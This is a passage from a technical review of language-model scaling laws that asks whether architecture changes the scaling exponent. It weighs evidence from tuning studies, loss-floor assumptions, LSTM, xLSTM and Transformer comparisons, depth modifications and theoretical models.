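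Random variation between runs could also affect the results, but the limitations section does not mention it. The main table gives one result per model, without error bars, and some changes in ranking rest on differences of less than one point. GLU's results suggest how large the irregularities can be. Its SuperGLUE score rises from 67.4 at Small to 74.5 at Base, falls to 74.3 at Large and then rises to 82.9 at XL, although its loss improves with each increase in size. The Large model may have had an unlucky fine-tuning run, or the settings may not have suited it, and one run isn't enough to tell which. For loss, the 2% variation that Bansal and colleagues saw between repeated runs would be about 0.03 to 0.04 here, nearly as large as most of the gaps between GLU and vanilla.

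### How much tuning matters

Later work suggests that whether a scaling law is visible at all can depend on tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained decoder-only Transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters) and the batch size (how much text is processed before each adjustment). They fitted a scaling law to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on the larger ones.

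With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably because poorly tuned models added too much noise. A law appeared with 64, but its predictions for larger models were weak, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. For example, different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The Tiny and Small models in the 2022 study fall within this range, since the vanilla versions have 16 million and 60 million parameters. If their settings were further from optimal than the larger models' settings, their losses were too high and the slopes too steep. An architecture could then get a high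 α because the shared settings suited its small versions badly.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found this pattern with a single architecture. They investigated why Kaplan and colleagues had advised growing models much faster than their training data in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues later advised growing both at the same rate. The two groups disagreed about the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for compute C. This differs from γ, the exponent for loss.

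Porian and colleagues first reproduced the older result, with a = 0.84 on one of their two datasets. Counting the FLOPs of the model's last layer lowered a to 0.71. The warmup period, during which the learning rate rises from a low value, had been too long for the small models, and shortening it lowered a to 0.60. Matching the later decline of the learning rate to each training run made little difference. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size brought a to 0.50, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues. Together, these changes lowered the exponent by about 0.34 with the same architecture. The changes to warmup and tuning also reduced the loss substantially in small runs but only slightly in large ones, so the untuned loss curve had been too steep.

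Li and colleagues trained Transformers with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate was four times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. Using one rate for all sizes could change the fitted law dramatically. Yet they recommend fixing the learning rate, or setting it by a formula, because picking the best of several rates at each size gave less stable fits. They suspect that the best rate they tried at each size differed from the true optimum by a varying amount.

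This advice seems to contradict that of Lourie and colleagues, but Li and colleagues varied only the learning rate, usually over three values, while Lourie and colleagues varied seven settings in hundreds of combinations. A small search may well add noise that a large one removes. Both papers have much the same implication for the 2022 study, since the training settings affected the fitted law in each.

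Poor reporting makes such effects hard to trace. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described how the researchers trained the models, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided their analysis code. The survey lists the 2022 study as providing neither code nor trained models, so outsiders can recalculate the slopes from the printed losses but cannot find out why the results differ.

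### A comparison that still depends on the floor

Thorough tuning does not remove the problem of the floor. Lourie and colleagues trained over 1,500 models, at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, to compare two versions of the Transformer. The versions differ in where they place normalization, an operation that rescales the token vectors to keep training stable. The original 2017 design normalizes after each attention or feed-forward step (post-normalization), while most later models, including the vanilla Transformer of the 2022 study, normalize before it (pre-normalization).

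Pre-normalization scaled better than post-normalization over the sizes tested. Which does better at larger sizes depends on whether the two designs share a floor. If they do, pre-normalization stays better, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-normalization does better. The data are not enough to tell which case holds, because estimates of the floor from separate samples of 128 runs per size varied widely.

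Lourie and colleagues favour pre-normalization because it is easier to tune and performs better at scales close to those measured, where the fitted laws are most reliable. It is also natural to assume a shared floor for two designs that have the same operations and train on the same text. That assumption is harder to defend for some comparisons in the 2022 study, such as attention versus convolutions with a fixed window.

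## Later evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent

The evidence since 2022 comes from controlled experiments, statistical analyses of published models, and theory. Experiments are the most direct test, because researchers can train two architectures on the same text and see whether the compute multiplier grows with scale.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The oldest evidence that architecture changes the exponent comes from comparing LSTMs with Transformers. Chen and colleagues write that in the 2020 comparison by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, Transformers had the better exponent for loss against parameters because they exploit long contexts. That comparison left open how the two architectures compare when compute is the limit.

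In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in compute. They trained a one-layer LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a Transformer with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of earlier models. All were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and used the same loss floor of 1.9 in every fit.

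The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the LSTM's compute relative to the Transformer's at equal loss nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The assumed loss floor matters less here than in the 2022 study because these losses are far above it, and floors from 1.6 to 2.2 gave similar exponents.

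The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage, however. It had one layer at every size and grew only wider, while the Transformers also grew deeper. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, but this gave worse results and a lower exponent. Training also traced the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens, while the Transformers could attend to 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change how the LSTM scales. The exponents differ by 39%, which is a lot for tuning to explain, but the exact figure is uncertain.

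The older Transformer had an exponent of 0.089 and the modern one 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat these as practically equal and conclude that the newer components improved only the constant factor. But the gap of 0.004 is larger than the statistical error of the fits, which is at most 0.001, and would raise the multiplier by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. A gap this small is easy to overlook beside the LSTM's result, especially over a narrow range of small models. It is also about the size of the difference Chen and colleagues later presented as an improvement in the exponent.

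### A newer recurrent network

Recurrent networks can scale better than the old LSTM did. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose computation grows linearly with text length. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5×10^22 FLOPs. For the same compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer throughout a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

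With 22 training tokens per parameter, the fitted exponents were 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At four higher ratios, the Transformer's exponent was between 0.047 and 0.049 and xLSTM's was 0.046 or 0.047. The Transformer's was slightly higher at every ratio, so the Transformer would eventually catch up with xLSTM if the curves continued unchanged. But these fits have no loss floor, and leaving it out greatly lowers the fitted exponents, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), so differences of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to support a forecast.

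Beck and colleagues' explanation for xLSTM's lead suggests that the lead is a constant factor. Compute-optimal models of both kinds lay close to a single curve of loss against model size. Because xLSTM needs less computation per token, it can use a larger model within the same compute budget. This difference grows with text length, but at a fixed length it should shrink as models get wider, because attention then makes up a smaller share of a Transformer's total computation. That might explain the Transformer's slightly higher exponent.

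Both architectures used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which could favour xLSTM. Even so, the experiment weakens any general argument, based on Performer's poor result in the 2022 study, that replacing softmax attention with something that needs less compute ruins scaling.

### Changing the Transformer's depth

Chen and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether changes to the Transformer itself can improve the exponent. They divided the network into an opening section, a core and a closing section, and tested two main changes.

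The first is a "boundary operator", which they apply before each pass through the core and again before the closing section. It takes the current vectors h, rescales them, and adds back the opening section's output e:

h → Norm(h) + k·e

Here k is a constant. This adds no parameters and almost no computation. The second change is model growth, in which training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through. The extra passes can reuse the core's parameters or start from copies that then train separately.

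Chen and colleagues tuned a separate training recipe for each architecture. They chose the settings using a model with about 210 million parameters, found the best number of training tokens per parameter at five compute budgets, chose when to grow the model, and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. The standard Transformer did best with about 5 tokens per parameter, and the growing models did best with 7 or 8. The main runs covered 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs.

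| Change to the standard Transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | Implied increase in exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.4% |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 | 2.6% |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4.0% |

The last column follows from the multiplier formula, in which M grows as C^(1 - γ₁/γ₂). For the growing model, M rises by a factor of 1.55/1.30, or 1.19, while C rises by a factor of 100. Therefore

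1 - γ₁/γ₂ = ln(1.19)/ln(100) ≈ 0.038

which makes γ₂ about 4% larger than γ₁. The exponents that Chen and colleagues fitted directly, 0.1113 and 0.1168, differ by 5%. On a second dataset they were 0.1095 and 0.1146, again about 5% apart.

An effect this small is visible only because the measurements are precise. Two runs of the standard model with the same recipe differed in loss by 0.0003, whereas Bansal and colleagues had allowed for random variation of 2%. Chen and colleagues calculated the multipliers by interpolating between measured losses, so only the exponents depend on the floor. All the fits share a floor estimated from the standard Transformer, and if the growing models had a slightly lower floor, their multiplier could rise without any improvement in the exponent. A hundredfold range of compute is too narrow to rule this out.

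Poor tuning can hide or exaggerate an advantage that grows with scale. When Chen and colleagues trained the model with the boundary operator using the standard Transformer's settings, it still had a lower loss, but its advantage no longer grew with scale. When every architecture kept the same learning rate at all sizes, the models whose advantage grows with scale looked better than they did with proper tuning, because the standard Transformer has the greatest need for a lower rate as it gets larger. The 2022 study used one recipe for all its architectures, so it was open to both errors.

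Growth gives the largest gain, but it is a training procedure as much as an architecture. The boundary operator is better evidence about architecture because the modified and standard networks have the same parameter count and FLOPs. Its implied gain is only 2.4%. Sharing parameters between passes, as the Universal Transformer does, changed only the constant factor. Without growth, the two-pass model with shared parameters needed 8% more compute than the one with separate parameters at 10^18 FLOPs and 6% more at 10^20.

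Chen and colleagues suspect that depth explains the gains. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that keeps getting larger, so later layers have less influence. Compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets increase, which would waste a growing share of their layers. The boundary operator rescales the total, and growth avoids spending compute on the extra layers early in training, when the network is still learning simple patterns.

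One experiment supports this explanation well. When Chen and colleagues widened models while keeping depth fixed, the boundary operator improved only the constant. Their estimate of how many layers affect the prediction gives mixed support. In the deeper networks at 10^20 FLOPs, the estimate was 24 layers with the operator and 20 without it. But at the standard depth, the operator barely changed the estimate, even though the operator's multiplier was rising.

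They then trained a growing model that ended with 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23×10^21 FLOPs, about eight times the largest budget in the fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. It used roughly a twentieth of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and scored about the same on 22 tasks. However, the two models had different training data, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation.

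The fitted curves give the growing model a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 when extrapolated to 10^25 FLOPs. The 7.4-billion-parameter run supports the curve for growing models, but Chen and colleagues report no standard Transformer trained with the same budget. If a standard model had also done better than its forecast, the multiplier could be smaller than 1.8. The projection to 10^25 extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest standard model, and a small error in the exponents would grow over that range.

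Other recent work suggests that mixtures of experts, the family that includes Switch, can also have a larger advantage over ordinary Transformers at larger compute budgets. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Krajewski and colleagues predict this growing advantage. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model that ran its middle layers twice improved faster with compute than one that did not. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repeated layers alone caused the faster improvement.

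Researchers have not agreed on how to treat the floor in such comparisons. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for testing architectures at five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, with a separate floor and exponent for each architecture. The version that uses the least compute estimates three quantities from five losses, so its estimates are about as uncertain as those from the five vanilla models in the 2022 study. The platform accepts a design as an improvement if the design's compute-optimal curve gives the lower loss. This test does not require separating the exponent from the floor.

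### Statistics on published models

Published models cover a wider range of designs and budgets than any of these experiments, but they also differ in training data, tokenization and tuning. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and found little sign that exponents had changed over time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of 22,000-fold.

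A change of the size that Chen and colleagues measured could easily go unnoticed in such data. If a new design had an exponent 5% higher, its multiplier would only about double as compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. A doubling equals eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, and differences in data or tuning between two published models could easily have as large an effect.

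A larger change could also be hard to recognize, because newer models generally use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. If an architecture's advantage grows with compute, successive models that use it will seem to reflect a series of new inventions, even if nobody has improved the design. For example, Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The two figures are close, but a gain at one scale is compatible with either a constant multiplier or a growing one.

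Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their small experiments to 2023 budgets and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and Hoffmann and colleagues' better split between parameters and data. This is a possible alternative to Ho and colleagues' account, but the total is sensitive to the exponents. It ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the exponents are 25% closer together or further apart and the loss at 10^16 FLOPs is held fixed. The 22,000-fold estimate is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that correcting it for selection bias might lower it about tenfold.

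### Theories of the exponent

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that architecture should not change the exponent, at least among models like today's Transformers. They attribute the reducible loss to three sources, each with a fixed exponent.

The first is incomplete training. As a model becomes confident in its predictions, the softmax makes the remaining corrections smaller, and loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If a model sees each text only once and the settings are well chosen, this time is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens D.

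The second source is limited width. A model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to the width m. The third is limited depth. Liu and Gore argue that most layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, which leaves an error inversely proportional to the number of layers ℓ. Together these give

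L = E + c₁·D^(-1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

The number of parameters N is roughly 12m²ℓ. If width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, both are proportional to N^(1/3), so the last two terms fall as N^(-1/3). The formula then matches Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with μ = ν = 1/3. With the best split of compute C between N and D, loss falls as C^(-1/6), an exponent of about 0.167. Architecture and data change only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

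Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. For four of the Pythia models, a public set with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they let the exponent for training time vary and found values from 0.31 to 0.37, close to one third. They consider the Pythia evidence for width and depth weaker because the range of sizes is limited. The formula also fits losses from Farseer and, after they excluded insufficiently trained models, from the Chinchilla experiments. But all three families are ordinary Transformers, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different architecture would have the same exponents. Liu and Gore present their argument as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

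They predict that looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times, will change only the coefficients unless looping alters the underlying mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this for parameter sharing, but not for the boundary operator and growth, whose multipliers rose with scale. The exponents fitted by Chen and colleagues (around 0.11) and by Gundlach and colleagues for Transformers (around 0.09) are also well below 0.167. The exponent implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, 0.154, is much closer.

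The theory could still be correct despite these results, because its formula holds only for large, well-trained models. Chen and colleagues' models may not have reached that regime, in which case the rising multiplier could be a temporary effect of small size. Alternatively, the boundary operator may change how layers combine their corrections, which would alter one of the three mechanisms. Training both designs with much more compute would help to show whether their exponents differ. The multiplier should level off if the exponents are the same and keep rising towards 2.7 if Chen and colleagues are right.

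Most other theories derive the exponent from patterns in the data, and in some of them architecture also helps determine it. Wang gives a simple model of how architecture could affect the exponent. Suppose a task has many components, and the j-th most important adds j^(-b) to the loss until the network learns it. If a network with resources N has learned the N^ρ most important components, the remaining loss falls as N^(-ρ(b-1)). Here b depends on the task, while ρ depends on the architecture and its training. With b = 1.6, the exponent is 0.15 if ρ is 0.25 and 0.30 if ρ is 0.5. Two architectures with the same ρ would have the same exponent, though their remaining losses could still differ by a constant factor. The model shows only that architectures could have different exponents, and Wang proposes experiments to look for such differences in real networks.

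Tasks with a known structure provide some evidence of this kind. Wang describes experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) on artificial languages built from hierarchical rules. Convolutional networks improved faster than Transformers on these languages because they combine neighbouring symbols and reuse the same weights, which matched the structure of the rules. In the 2022 study, which used real text, convolutions scaled worse than the vanilla Transformer.

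Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), studied models that predict the forces on atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. A network can have this symmetry built in or learn it from examples. Wang reports that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that building in the symmetry changes the exponents for parameters, data and compute. This inductive bias holds exactly for every example. Ordinary text has no known symmetry as exact, so designers of language models have less to build in.
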